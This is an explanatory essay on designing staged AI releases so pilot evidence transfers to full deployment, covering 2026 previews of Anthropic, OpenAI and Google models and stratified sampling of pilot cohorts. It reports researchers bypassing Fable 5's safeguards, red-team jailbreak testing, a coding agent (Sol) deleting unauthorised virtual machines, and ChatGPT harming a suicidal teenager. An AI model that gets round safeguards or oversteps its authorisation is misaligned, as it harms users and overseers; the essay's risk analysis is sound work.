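# Designing staged AI rollouts whose evidence transfers to full deployment

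## What is a staged rollout, and why can a small stage mislead?

A staged rollout is the release of a product in steps. The developer opens it to a small group, or in a restricted form, watches what happens, and then decides whether to open it further. AI developers do this because a fault that surfaces early hurts fewer people, and because early use gives evidence about later use. Limiting harm is easier than getting good evidence. Restricting a release to a thousand users keeps most kinds of harm small, whoever those users are, but their experience can guide a decision about millions of other people only if they resemble those people in the ways that affect the results.

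A *stage* is a period before wider release in which a system's users, uses or permissions are limited. The users or conversations in it make up the *cohort*. *Full deployment* is the release that the stage should inform, with its own users, uses, scale and duration. A *hazard* is a way in which the system could cause or contribute to harm, such as giving a wrong dose of medicine or writing working malware for a thief. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses "risk source" for essentially the same thing, and keeps "risk" for the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Separating hazard from risk is useful because one wrong dose in a pilot is enough to reveal a hazard but is very little evidence of how often it will recur.

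The *representativeness gap* is the difference between what a stage shows and what full deployment would show. A pilot among the company's own engineers, who like trying to break the system, may produce more failures per conversation than public use would, while a pilot among contented long-time customers may produce fewer. A stage's result *transfers* when someone can justify using it to estimate or bound what full deployment would show.

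That justification can form part of a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are common in other industries, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the methods for building them for advanced general-purpose AI are still immature, with little guidance on how to use the results of risk analysis in the argument. It also warns that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and so may create a false sense of safety. When a pilot's users meet no serious failures, the claim that few other users will meet them still needs its own support, and this step in the argument is easy to skip.

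An imaginary developer plans to release an assistant to 100 million weekly users, who will each hold 10 conversations a week, or 1 billion in total. The developer first opens it to 20,000 users for four weeks, and they hold 800,000 conversations. If nothing serious goes wrong, what can the developer conclude about an ordinary week after launch?

### What a developer can hold back

The answer depends partly on how the developer restricted the stage, since a stage gives the least evidence about whatever the developer held back.

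The most familiar restriction limits *users* to a group such as staff, invited testers, paying customers or the residents of one country. This group gets the finished system, but other people may use it differently. The first users are often the company's own employees. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about internal use than about public releases.

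A developer can also restrict *permissions*, so that people use the system without some of its powers. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) list many settings that a developer can adjust besides the number of users. These include whether the system can browse the web, make telephone calls, run code or keep a memory, how long a chain of actions it may take, and whether users may fine-tune it (train it further). If an assistant spends a month only drafting e-mails, which people then send themselves, the developer can't observe in that month whether it would send one to the wrong person.

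Staging by *model size* means releasing a smaller and weaker version first. The concern here is more about differences in the system than differences in its users. Shevlane and colleagues point out that some capabilities emerge only at greater scale, so tests on the small model may show no sign of them.

Lastly, a developer can stage by *share of traffic*, sending perhaps 1% of live requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. Engineers call this a canary release. If the split is random, the cohort resembles the current user base, which isn't guaranteed when users are invited, and the developer can compare the two versions. The results still may not hold over longer periods, at larger scale or for future users.

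Real rollouts combine these restrictions, and people keep proposing new ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes sorting access by the user's purpose (learning, exploration or frontier work) and having regulators, instead of developers, run the tiers.

### From GPT-2 to gradual exposure

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2019. Over nine months, OpenAI released four versions of increasing size, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that OpenAI did research internally and with outside partners between releases, and that the approach set off a debate, though some still recommend it. According to Solaiman, the time between stages is for work that lowers risk, such as watching for malicious use and studying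 potential harms. Substantial research of this kind generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

A staged release also depends on the developer controlling when each stage begins. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the model's weights later. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model even if the developer shuts down its service. The developer can't recall those copies. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

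In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues presented a more general form of the idea in a diagram of gradual exposure. The developer gathers evidence about a model's safety through evaluations and early, small-scale deployment, and increases the model's contact with the outside world as the evidence grows. More users, more tools and more autonomy all count as exposure, so GPT-2's release in four sizes is a special case. They also warn that if a model is capable enough and poorly enough aligned (that is, if its behaviour departs far enough from what its developer intended), even a restricted, small-scale deployment could pose extreme risk, meaning roughly tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Reading the pilot's results carefully would not help with such a model, because the pilot itself could cause the harm.

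Developers were still opening new models to selected users first in 2026, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* builds partly on Solaiman's gradient, which runs from fully closed to fully open systems.

### Six sources of the gap

Suppose the imaginary developer's four weeks pass without a serious incident. The weeks after launch could still go differently for at least six reasons, and several of them can apply at once.

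The pilot may have contained too few interactions to reveal a rare fault. For example, the assistant might confuse two medicines, but only when a user misspells one of them in a particular way. Perhaps nobody made that mistake during the pilot, so the developer had no chance to see the fault, even though the assistant already had it. Somebody will very likely make the mistake when there are a billion conversations a week.

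Collecting more conversations doesn't help if the pilot's users differ from the people who will use the full release. Early-release volunteers are often keen and technically confident, and if they are recruited in English, they will write mostly in English. Ziosi and colleagues report that language models tend to be less safe and less capable in languages with little text available for training. The pilot's failure rate could therefore be accurate for English but much too low for users who write in Amharic.

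A small stage can also mislead because people who want the system to fail may not take part. A fraudster has little reason to join a pilot, where the developer can look closely at each account, and good reason to wait for the launch, when they can profit from one working trick many times over. A pilot without incidents may therefore mean only that nobody tried to exploit the system. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on models already in production at Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. This total doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, but it does show that people can find many successful attacks when they look for them.

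Some harms take longer to develop than a stage lasts. Ziosi and colleagues describe the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over months and many separate chats, ChatGPT had given the teenager harmful advice and instructions and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. A four-week pilot would have ended before such a history could build up, and a reviewer who read the chats one at a time would have missed its extent.

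People also learn over time what a system can do. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps of reasoning. Shevlane and colleagues use this as an example of a capability that researchers had overlooked. Similarly, users in the assistant's eighth month might find more uses for it, helpful or harmful, than the pilot users did, even if the developer had changed nothing.

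Users can also affect one another. Suppose the assistant tells a driver about a quiet side road that runs past a school. This is good advice for one driver, but if 50,000 drivers get it on the same morning, the road jams and children have to cross through the traffic. No reviewer of the pilot's conversations would have marked that answer as wrong, and some hazards of this kind appear only with more users than any small stage has. AI systems can affect one another too, and Shevlane and colleagues cite a changing environment with many interacting agents as one reason nobody can fully anticipate a model's behaviour before deployment.

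The product that launches may also differ from the one tested in the pilot. For example, the developer might add web browsing before launch because pilot users kept asking for it. A hostile web page could then feed instructions to the assistant, which could not have happened during the pilot. Shevlane and colleagues mention two typical updates, fine-tuning on data from the deployment and wider access to external tools. They want developers to evaluate any update that could increase risk before it goes live, and suggest that a large change could require repeating the whole assessment. A good pilot is supposed to lead to changes, but each repair that improves the product also makes the pilot's evidence a little more out of date.

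Of these six, only the shortage of interactions is sure to ease as a pilot grows. With ten times as many volunteers, the developer would be much more likely to see the misspelt medicine, and perhaps somewhat more likely to notice effects between users. But if the developer recruits in the same way, hardly any of the volunteers will speak Amharic. The fraudsters can still wait, and the pilot will still last only four weeks.

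### What 76 experts made of staging

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and weapons of mass destruction. The specialists rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures, including "deploying powerful models in stages", would effectively reduce four kinds of risk.

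| Kind of risk | Strongly agree that staging would reduce it | Somewhat agree | Total | Total for the top-rated measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 31.6% | 30.3% | 62% | 91% |
| Disruption of critical sectors | 26.3% | 32.9% | 59% | 91% |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 23.7% | 34.2% | 58% | 80% |
| Negative effects on democratic processes | 25.0% | 26.3% | 51% | 72% |

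A majority backed staging for every kind of risk, though only narrowly for risks to democratic processes, and other measures did considerably better. Only six of the 27 measures scored lower for critical sectors, and only five did for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Respondents called staging infeasible in fewer than 2% of their ratings. When they had to choose the ten measures that would work best together, 41% included staging. AI safety specialists made up 29 of the 76 respondents and more than half of those who chose staging.

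In written comments, the experts argued that staging gives developers a chance to find problems before the whole public encounters them. Their objections match several sources of the gap: some risks appear only at scale or with a more diverse set of users, bad actors can wait for the full release, and a smooth early stage can give false assurance. Respondents also proposed measures that would complement staging, such as A/B tests, in which a developer gives different users different versions and compares the results, and automatic rollbacks to an earlier version.

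The agreement figures probably overstate experts' support for staging as companies practise it. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Only a quarter of the 303 experts they targeted took part, and 7.9% of participants came from industry, where the people who run rollouts work. The question was also about reducing risk, so an expert could agree that staging does this, because fewer people encounter a fault in the first weeks, and still doubt that a pilot without problems predicts how full deployment will go.

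## Who is let into the early stages of AI releases, and what is learned from them?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave a limited group access to a powerful new model while keeping it from the public. Anthropic and OpenAI went on to broad releases within weeks, but most of the evidence they gave for doing so came from people other than those first users.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

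When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A model that finds such flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so Anthropic offered it to organisations that would use it to repair their own software.

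Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to decide who needs protecting first, but the partners bear very little resemblance to people who use a chatbot at home.

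By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic concluded that defenders were now held back by checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than by finding them. Some of this evidence carries over well to a wider release. If the model can find a flaw for Cisco, it can find the same flaw for an attacker who has the same permissions. The partners' experience is much weaker evidence about rates, such as how often the public would try to misuse the model or how often a safeguard would stop them.

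Anthropic needed that second kind of evidence to widen access. On 2 June it wrote that a general release would require highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

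In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that its safeguards were now robust enough. The main ones were new classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks and mistaken blocks.

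Anthropic's evidence that the classifiers worked came mostly from people who had tried to break them. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults, without producing a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole range of forbidden behaviour. One outside partner tried harmful single requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, did make progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Glasswing's members could hardly have supplied this evidence, because they had spent two months doing defensive work with a different model and did not have the new classifiers to test.

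Anthropic kept the restricted programme going alongside the public one. Glasswing members could move to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

### Three days of general access

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everybody. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

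People can disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the comparison bears on the right question, which is what an attacker gains from Fable 5 that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic then trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* described the episode as an 18-day standoff ended by a single filter.

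Testers worked on Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, but the company was retraining them within days of release, after Amazon researchers outside its test programme bypassed them. The restricted stage, Glasswing, had given little warning. Amazon's cloud division took part from the beginning, but the safeguards were not introduced until Fable 5.

The restricted programme began as an invitation to about 50 organisations and is now a standing arrangement beside the public release. On 26 June the government approved a set of US organisations for Mythos 5, ahead of Glasswing's other members. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply. Glasswing's members move to the level called Specialized Access, and the models on offer include Mythos 5.1.

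### Thirteen days of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's preview was much shorter. On 26 June the company opened GPT-5.6, three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, to what OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes as a small group of trusted partners. They could use the models through the company's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, but not through ChatGPT. The US government had asked OpenAI to limit access, and OpenAI told it who was taking part. OpenAI released the models generally on 9 July.

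The preview had most of the safeguards that a public release would need. OpenAI had trained the models to refuse forbidden requests, classifiers checked answers as they were written and could pause or withhold them, and flagged activity could lead to a review of the whole account. OpenAI wanted to learn whether these measures held back misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. Trusted partners can show reasonably well whether the safeguards interfere with legitimate use, at least for their own kinds of work. They are a poor test of whether the safeguards hold back misuse, because OpenAI had presumably picked partners who wouldn't misuse the models.

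OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, at the start and end of the preview. It judged the safeguards sufficient "for the preview period" in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), and sufficient for general availability 13 days later in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Much of the text is the same in both cards, including the forecasts OpenAI made by replaying old conversations with the new model, but the differences are more informative.

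| Subject | Card of 26 June | Card of 9 July | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking of cyber misuse | Describes new safeguards | Adds that Sol's safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models | OpenAI's comparison with earlier models |
| Attack on a simulated company network | No UK AISI result | Sol completed a 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, with early access |
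| Sabotage of AI safety research | No UK AISI result | No confirmed case when testers did not prompt it | UK AISI, with early access |
| Coding agents exceeding their instructions | More often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely | The same | Replays and monitoring of use inside OpenAI |
| Resistance to a trained attacker model | Not included | OpenAI added this on 3 August | OpenAI's automated red teaming |

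The July card also has a change log. Of the dated changes marked in its text, one from 27 June corrects how some plots combined their data, and the August addition describes the attacker model. Neither is about what partners did in the preview. The card's main points and its accounts of the model's behaviour, capabilities and outside tests aren't about that either. The card attributes those findings to benchmarks, replays, OpenAI's own staff and specialist testers.

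The tenfold increase in blocking is relative to previous models, so it doesn't establish that blocking became stricter between June and July, or that the preview prompted the increase. OpenAI said it needed to withstand attackers who adapt, and a preview among trusted partners would have revealed little about them. The card's main points include the friction that OpenAI had hoped to measure, but give no number for it. The stricter measures can get in the way of harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

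The partners may well have reported needless blocks and bugs that OpenAI fixed without announcing it, which would have been a good use of the 13-day preview. But the UK AISI results are more help than the preview to outsiders who want to know why safeguards that were good enough for a few partners were also good enough for the public.

OpenAI reports that UK AISI considers Sol capable of attacking at least small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside them and someone has directed it to attack. The institute warned that its test networks were simpler and smaller than real ones. The tests measured what the model can do when experts push it, so its 7 successes in 10 attempts don't estimate how often attacks will happen after release.

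### What OpenAI's own staff found

OpenAI's employees used GPT-5.6 before any partner did, and this earlier stage did produce findings about the model's behaviour. OpenAI monitored its coding agents and found that, more often than GPT-5.5, Sol took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, an employee authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, killed the programs running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work.

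OpenAI cautioned that such results indicate risk inside the company but don't directly measure safety outside it, because staff and outside users use the model differently. OpenAI suspects that the problem is partly due to the model's persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use widely. If the public mostly uses lower settings, the rate inside the company may overestimate the rate for ordinary users. It could still be about right for an outside programmer who leaves Sol running all night at the highest setting.

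The employees were also in a good position to notice the model's mistakes. A programmer who asks the model to delete one machine will complain if it deletes a different one, but a member of the public who gets a confident but false answer about tax may not find out until much later, or at all.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google made a similar choice. On 30 September 2026, AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* that Google would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now and release it only on a restricted basis. "For now" implies that Google expected to widen access eventually. If Google vets its early users as carefully as Anthropic and OpenAI did, it will have the same difficulty using those users' experience to justify wider access.

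### Limiting harm and learning about the public

A developer should invite different people to an early stage depending on whether it wants to limit harm or forecast full deployment. To limit harm, it picks users who are competent, accountable and well-intentioned, and turns away anyone it can't check. But that excludes some of the people it would need to include to forecast full deployment, such as the careless, the very young, the desperate and the criminal, so more effective vetting makes the early stage less like the full release.

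The bias can also make a system look worse than it is. Suppose the imaginary developer of the assistant fills its 20,000 pilot places with vetted security staff, and 30% of their conversations are about computer security, compared with 1% of the public's. All of these conversations are harmless, but the assistant's filter wrongly blocks 5% of those about security and 0.02% of the rest. In the pilot's 800,000 conversations, it makes about 12,000 mistaken blocks, a rate of 1.5%. At that rate, a billion conversations a week would lead to 15 million mistaken blocks. With the public's mix of conversations, the real number would be about 700,000. Because the pilot overstates the problem by a factor of more than 20, the developer might delay the launch or weaken the filter.

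The same pilot would instead underestimate fraud, and the developer couldn't use arithmetic to correct a count of zero cases.

Anthropic's April plan offered one way to ease the conflict. It would launch its new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, which was less dangerous than Mythos Preview, and refine them there. The public, including attackers, could then test the safeguards while access to the most capable model stayed restricted. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic described its classifiers as an extension of ones it had already been running on its models. The arrangement is clever, but it probably understates the pressure the safeguards will face later, because a criminal has less reason to spend a month breaking into a model that can't help them much.

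Both companies also launched with deliberately strict safeguards that they planned to loosen later. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, which means starting conservatively and improving based on real-world use. The companies then learn about mistaken blocks from the public. I think this is reasonable for mistaken blocks, because each one does little harm and the person affected usually notices it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to missed attacks, because a successful attacker doesn't want to report a fault in the filter. OpenAI acknowledges that no evaluation can represent every product configuration, attack or real workflow, and it keeps a process for quickly fixing newly discovered jailbreaks.

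### Who should choose the first users?

OpenAI accepted the government's request for a limited preview but objected to making such requests normal. It said that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including developers, businesses, partners in other countries and the defenders the process is supposed to help. In the preview's system card, OpenAI made a related case for broad access. Its tests suggested that the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. This gives defenders an advantage, but it may shrink as models improve, so each month of restriction would use up some of it.

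Anthropic's own figures partly support this objection. By June, Anthropic had invited about 200 organisations to Glasswing, but it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. A hospital outside the programme benefits when a partner repairs software the hospital uses, but it can't use the programme's tools to search its own systems for flaws.

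One reason to restrict early access is that some harm can't be reversed. OpenAI can withdraw a model within hours, but that doesn't undo an attack that has already shut down a hospital's wards. Shevlane and colleagues warn that even a small deployment could pose extreme risk if the model is dangerous enough, and this applies more strongly to a large one. Restricted access also gives defenders a head start. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and every flaw that its partners repaired before then was one fewer for attackers to use. I find the case for restriction persuasive for a model like Mythos Preview without its safeguards. It is weaker for a model whose dangerous abilities the developer can mostly block, and weaker still if defenders find flaws much faster than they can repair them.

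It is still unclear who should choose the participants. A developer knows its model best, but it also has customers to please. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, were Glasswing partners and also offered Mythos Preview to participants through their cloud services. A government may know about threats that the company doesn't, and it answers to people who aren't customers. But it can still choose participants in ways that make the rollout less informative. The June order sorted users by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone will misuse a model. It would also have excluded most of the world's languages and working habits from the evidence.

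The companies objected more to how the government was involved than to its being involved at all. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying that standard to other models would halt nearly all new releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. OpenAI was working with the government on a repeatable process for future releases. Both positions leave developers more power than *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which proposes that regulators run the tiers of access.

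Published criteria would make the choice fairer and easier to check, whoever applied them. They would not by themselves make the first users representative, since a security team that qualifies for special access still differs from ordinary users. A developer could instead admit two groups at once, giving vetted specialists the full model and a sample of ordinary users a version with its dangerous functions blocked. The developer would then learn what the model can do from the specialists, and how the version meant for the public behaves in ordinary use from the second group.

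Developers also need such evidence after general release. In August OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT and kept the safeguards from the July card, so the public was soon using a model the June partners had never tried.

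## How should a cohort be chosen so that its results carry over?

A developer that wants to forecast from a stage has to decide whom to let in and how to estimate everyone else's results from theirs. Both are easier if it first divides its users into *strata*, groups that it samples or analyses separately. The imaginary assistant's users fall into three strata: people in crisis, such as those thinking about suicide; teenagers who aren't in crisis; and ordinary users, meaning everyone else.

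### The transfer formula

The failure rate at full deployment is a weighted average of the rates in the strata:

full-deployment failure rate = sum over all strata of (stratum's share of full deployment × failure rate in that stratum)

| Stratum | Share of full deployment | Failures per 10,000 conversations | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Teenagers | 8% | 5 | 0.4 |
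| People in crisis | 2% | 40 | 0.8 |
| Everyone | 100% | | 2.1 |

At a billion conversations a week, a failure rate of 2.1 per 10,000 produces 210,000 failures a week. People in crisis hold 2% of the conversations but account for 38% of the failures.

A developer with an existing product can estimate the shares from its current traffic. It can't observe the failure rates of full deployment in advance, so it uses the stage's rates instead. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out when this substitution is justified. In its example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older. They can weight each age group's result in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population. This gives the right answer if New Yorkers respond as people of the same age do in Los Angeles, but that is a causal assumption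 that the trial's data can't establish.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because explicit assumptions invite criticism. A developer that uses the transfer formula makes four assumptions.

### When pilot rates can go into the formula

A pilot has to include users from every stratum, because reweighting can't produce a failure rate for a stratum with no conversations. *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis* (Tipton, 2014) describes this problem, called a coverage error, in a trial of a mathematics programme in 73 schools. Tipton used 26 characteristics to sort the 1,713 Texas schools that the trial was meant to inform into nine strata. The organisers had tried to pick a sample that would generalise, but it contained no schools from one stratum, which had smaller schools with more low-achieving pupils. A pilot that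 admits only adults has the same problem, and its developer should leave teenagers out of either the forecast or the launch.

The strata must also capture what drives failure, so that the assistant fails as often in each stratum of the pilot as it will in the same stratum at full deployment. *The use of propensity scores to assess the generalizability of results* (Stuart, Cole and colleagues, 2010) describes the equivalent assumption for trials as the hardest to meet. That assumption is that researchers have measured every trait that affects both who takes part and how much the treatment helps them.

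Pearl and Bareinboim show how a stratum that seems sensible can violate this condition. If the Los Angeles researchers don't know people's ages, they might group them by language skill instead. But people with the same skill may be older in one city than in the other, and their response depends on age rather than skill. A developer that doesn't know its users' ages might similarly create a stratum for homework help. Suppose 90% of these conversations in the pilot come from parents and teachers, for whom the assistant fails once per 10,000 conversations, and 10% come from teenagers, for whom it fails five times per 10,000. The stratum's overall rate is 1.4 per 10,000. If teenagers account for 80% of homework conversations after launch, the rate will be 4.2, three times what the developer estimated, even if it correctly predicted the stratum's share of all conversations.

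Strata defined by what happens during a conversation have a further problem, because the assistant can change their share of traffic. If a new version keeps distressed people talking for longer, crisis conversations will make up a larger share of its traffic than of the old version's. Where possible, it is safer to define strata by facts that precede the conversation, such as the user's age.

The system and the measurement have to stay the same between pilot and launch. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that results obtained with one model version and AI-literate participants may not hold for another version or less experienced users.

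Measurement is easier to overlook. Nobody will read all 800,000 conversations, so the developer will probably have an AI model grade them. Graders are rarely equally reliable across strata, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends its method to estimate a grader's errors separately in each one. If the grader catches 90% of failures among ordinary users and teenagers but only half of those among people in crisis, the measured rate will be 1.57 failures per 10,000 instead of 2.1. False alarms can distort the rate more. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 adds about 10 failures per 10,000, nearly five times the true rate.

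Human graders differ too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated answers to people in distress agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. If a developer changes its graders or their instructions between pilot and launch, the measured rate may change even if the assistant and its users stay the same.

Lastly, one user's exposure must not affect another's outcome. An assistant that sends thousands of drivers down the same side road breaks this condition, and reweighting the results of a small pilot wouldn't reveal the traffic jam it would cause.

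### Twenty people in crisis

The easiest way to fill a pilot is to announce it and take the first 20,000 volunteers. If ordinary users account for 98.9% of the pilot's conversations, teenagers 1% and people in crisis 0.1%, the pilot's failure rate will be about 1.08 per 10,000 conversations, even if it measures the rate in each group perfectly. The developer would expect 108,000 weekly failures after launch but get 210,000.

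Software companies have long known that volunteers differ from typical users. When Mozilla asked Firefox users to share performance data, fewer than 3% agreed, and Mozilla worried that they might not be representative. CRoCS, a security research group at Masaryk University, found that beta testers and standard users came from significantly different mixes of countries. It advises companies to choose testers more carefully when they have fewer of them. *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software* (Li, Kivett and colleagues, 2011) reports earlier findings that software producers need to adjust their predictions for such differences.

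The first users of a public product can be just as unusual. In early 2023, roughly 80% of ChatGPT's weekly users had traditionally male names, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that by July 2025, 52% of users whose names could be classified had typically feminine ones. The mix of users will keep changing during full deployment, so a developer has to keep updating the shares in the formula.

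Reweighting corrects the volunteers' bias. The developer calculates a failure rate for each stratum and combines the rates using the full-deployment shares of 90%, 8% and 2%. Stuart and colleagues call this post-stratification. In their example, men make up 20% of a trial but 50% of the population, so researchers estimate the effect for men and women separately and average the two equally. Over many repetitions of the volunteer pilot, the reweighted estimates would average 2.1.

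The estimate from any single pilot could be far off, though. Only 800 of its conversations are with people in crisis, and about 3 of those fail. Each of those failures adds 0.25 per 10,000 to the reweighted rate, or 25,000 failures a week to the forecast. About one pilot in 25 would by chance contain no crisis failures, giving an estimate of around 1.3 per 10,000.

Those 800 conversations also come from just 20 people, with 40 conversations each. If one person describes their feelings in a way the assistant keeps misreading, all three failures could come from that person's conversations. The pilot then provides even less evidence about other people in crisis than 800 conversations with different people would.

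A better remedy is *enrichment*, the deliberate oversampling of users or conversations in which failure is more likely. Raising the share of people in crisis to 10% of the pilot gives the developer 2,000 such users, 80,000 conversations with them and about 320 failures. A developer can also oversample difficult conversations, regardless of the user.

### How many places each group should get

The simplest rule is proportional allocation. If a stratum contains 20% of the target population, Tipton (2020) advises recruiting 20% of the sample from it. The cohort then has the same mix of strata as full deployment, so its raw failure rate needs no reweighting. Tipton (2014) also values the method because it is easy to explain to the people who will use the results.

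Neyman allocation makes the overall estimate as precise as possible for a given number of conversations. If conversations are independent, the variance of the reweighted failure rate is the sum over strata of *W*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *W* is a stratum's share of full deployment, *p* is its failure rate and *n* is its number of pilot conversations. Adding one conversation to a stratum lowers the variance by about *W*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*². If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the developer can improve the estimate by moving a conversation from the second to the first. The best split therefore makes the reductions equal, so *n* is proportional to *W*√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

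When failures are rare, each group's share of the pilot should be roughly proportional to its share of all users times the square root of its failure rate. The assistant fails people in crisis 40 times as often as ordinary users, so the developer should sample them at √40, or about 6.3, times the rate for ordinary users. The pilot would then have roughly 75% ordinary users, 15% teenagers and 10% people in crisis.

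The standard errors in the table show how far an estimate would typically miss by chance, assuming conversations are independent. All rates are per 10,000 conversations.

| Cohort | Ordinary / teenagers / crisis | Raw rate | Expected crisis failures | Standard error of the reweighted overall rate | Standard error of the crisis rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 98.9% / 1% / 0.1% | 1.08 | 3 | 0.50 | 22 |
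| Proportional | 90% / 8% / 2% | 2.1 | 64 | 0.16 | 5 |
| Neyman (rounded) | 75% / 15% / 10% | 5.5 | 320 | 0.13 | 2.2 |

Replacing volunteers with a proportional sample accounts for most of the improvement in the estimate of the overall rate. Switching from proportional to Neyman allocation reduces the error by only about another sixth, and a developer that forgets to reweight will report 5.5 instead of 2.1. If only the overall rate matters, proportional allocation is nearly as good and harder to misuse. The reason to use Neyman allocation here is that it also more than halves the error in the crisis rate.

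Neyman allocation won't always do that, because it is designed to estimate the overall failure rate precisely and gives few places to a group too small to affect that rate much. Real crisis groups may be much smaller than 2%. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If people in crisis held 0.15% of the assistant's conversations, Neyman allocation would give them less than 1% of the pilot, and the developer would expect about 27 failures among them. One bad answer to a suicidal person can do more harm than thousands of ordinary mistakes, so the developer should set a minimum size for that stratum, regardless of the formula's result, and report its failure rate separately.

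The shares also have to be in the same unit as the failure rate. To estimate a failure rate per conversation, the developer needs each stratum's share of conversations, which can differ from its share of users. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages, a third of its figure for users.

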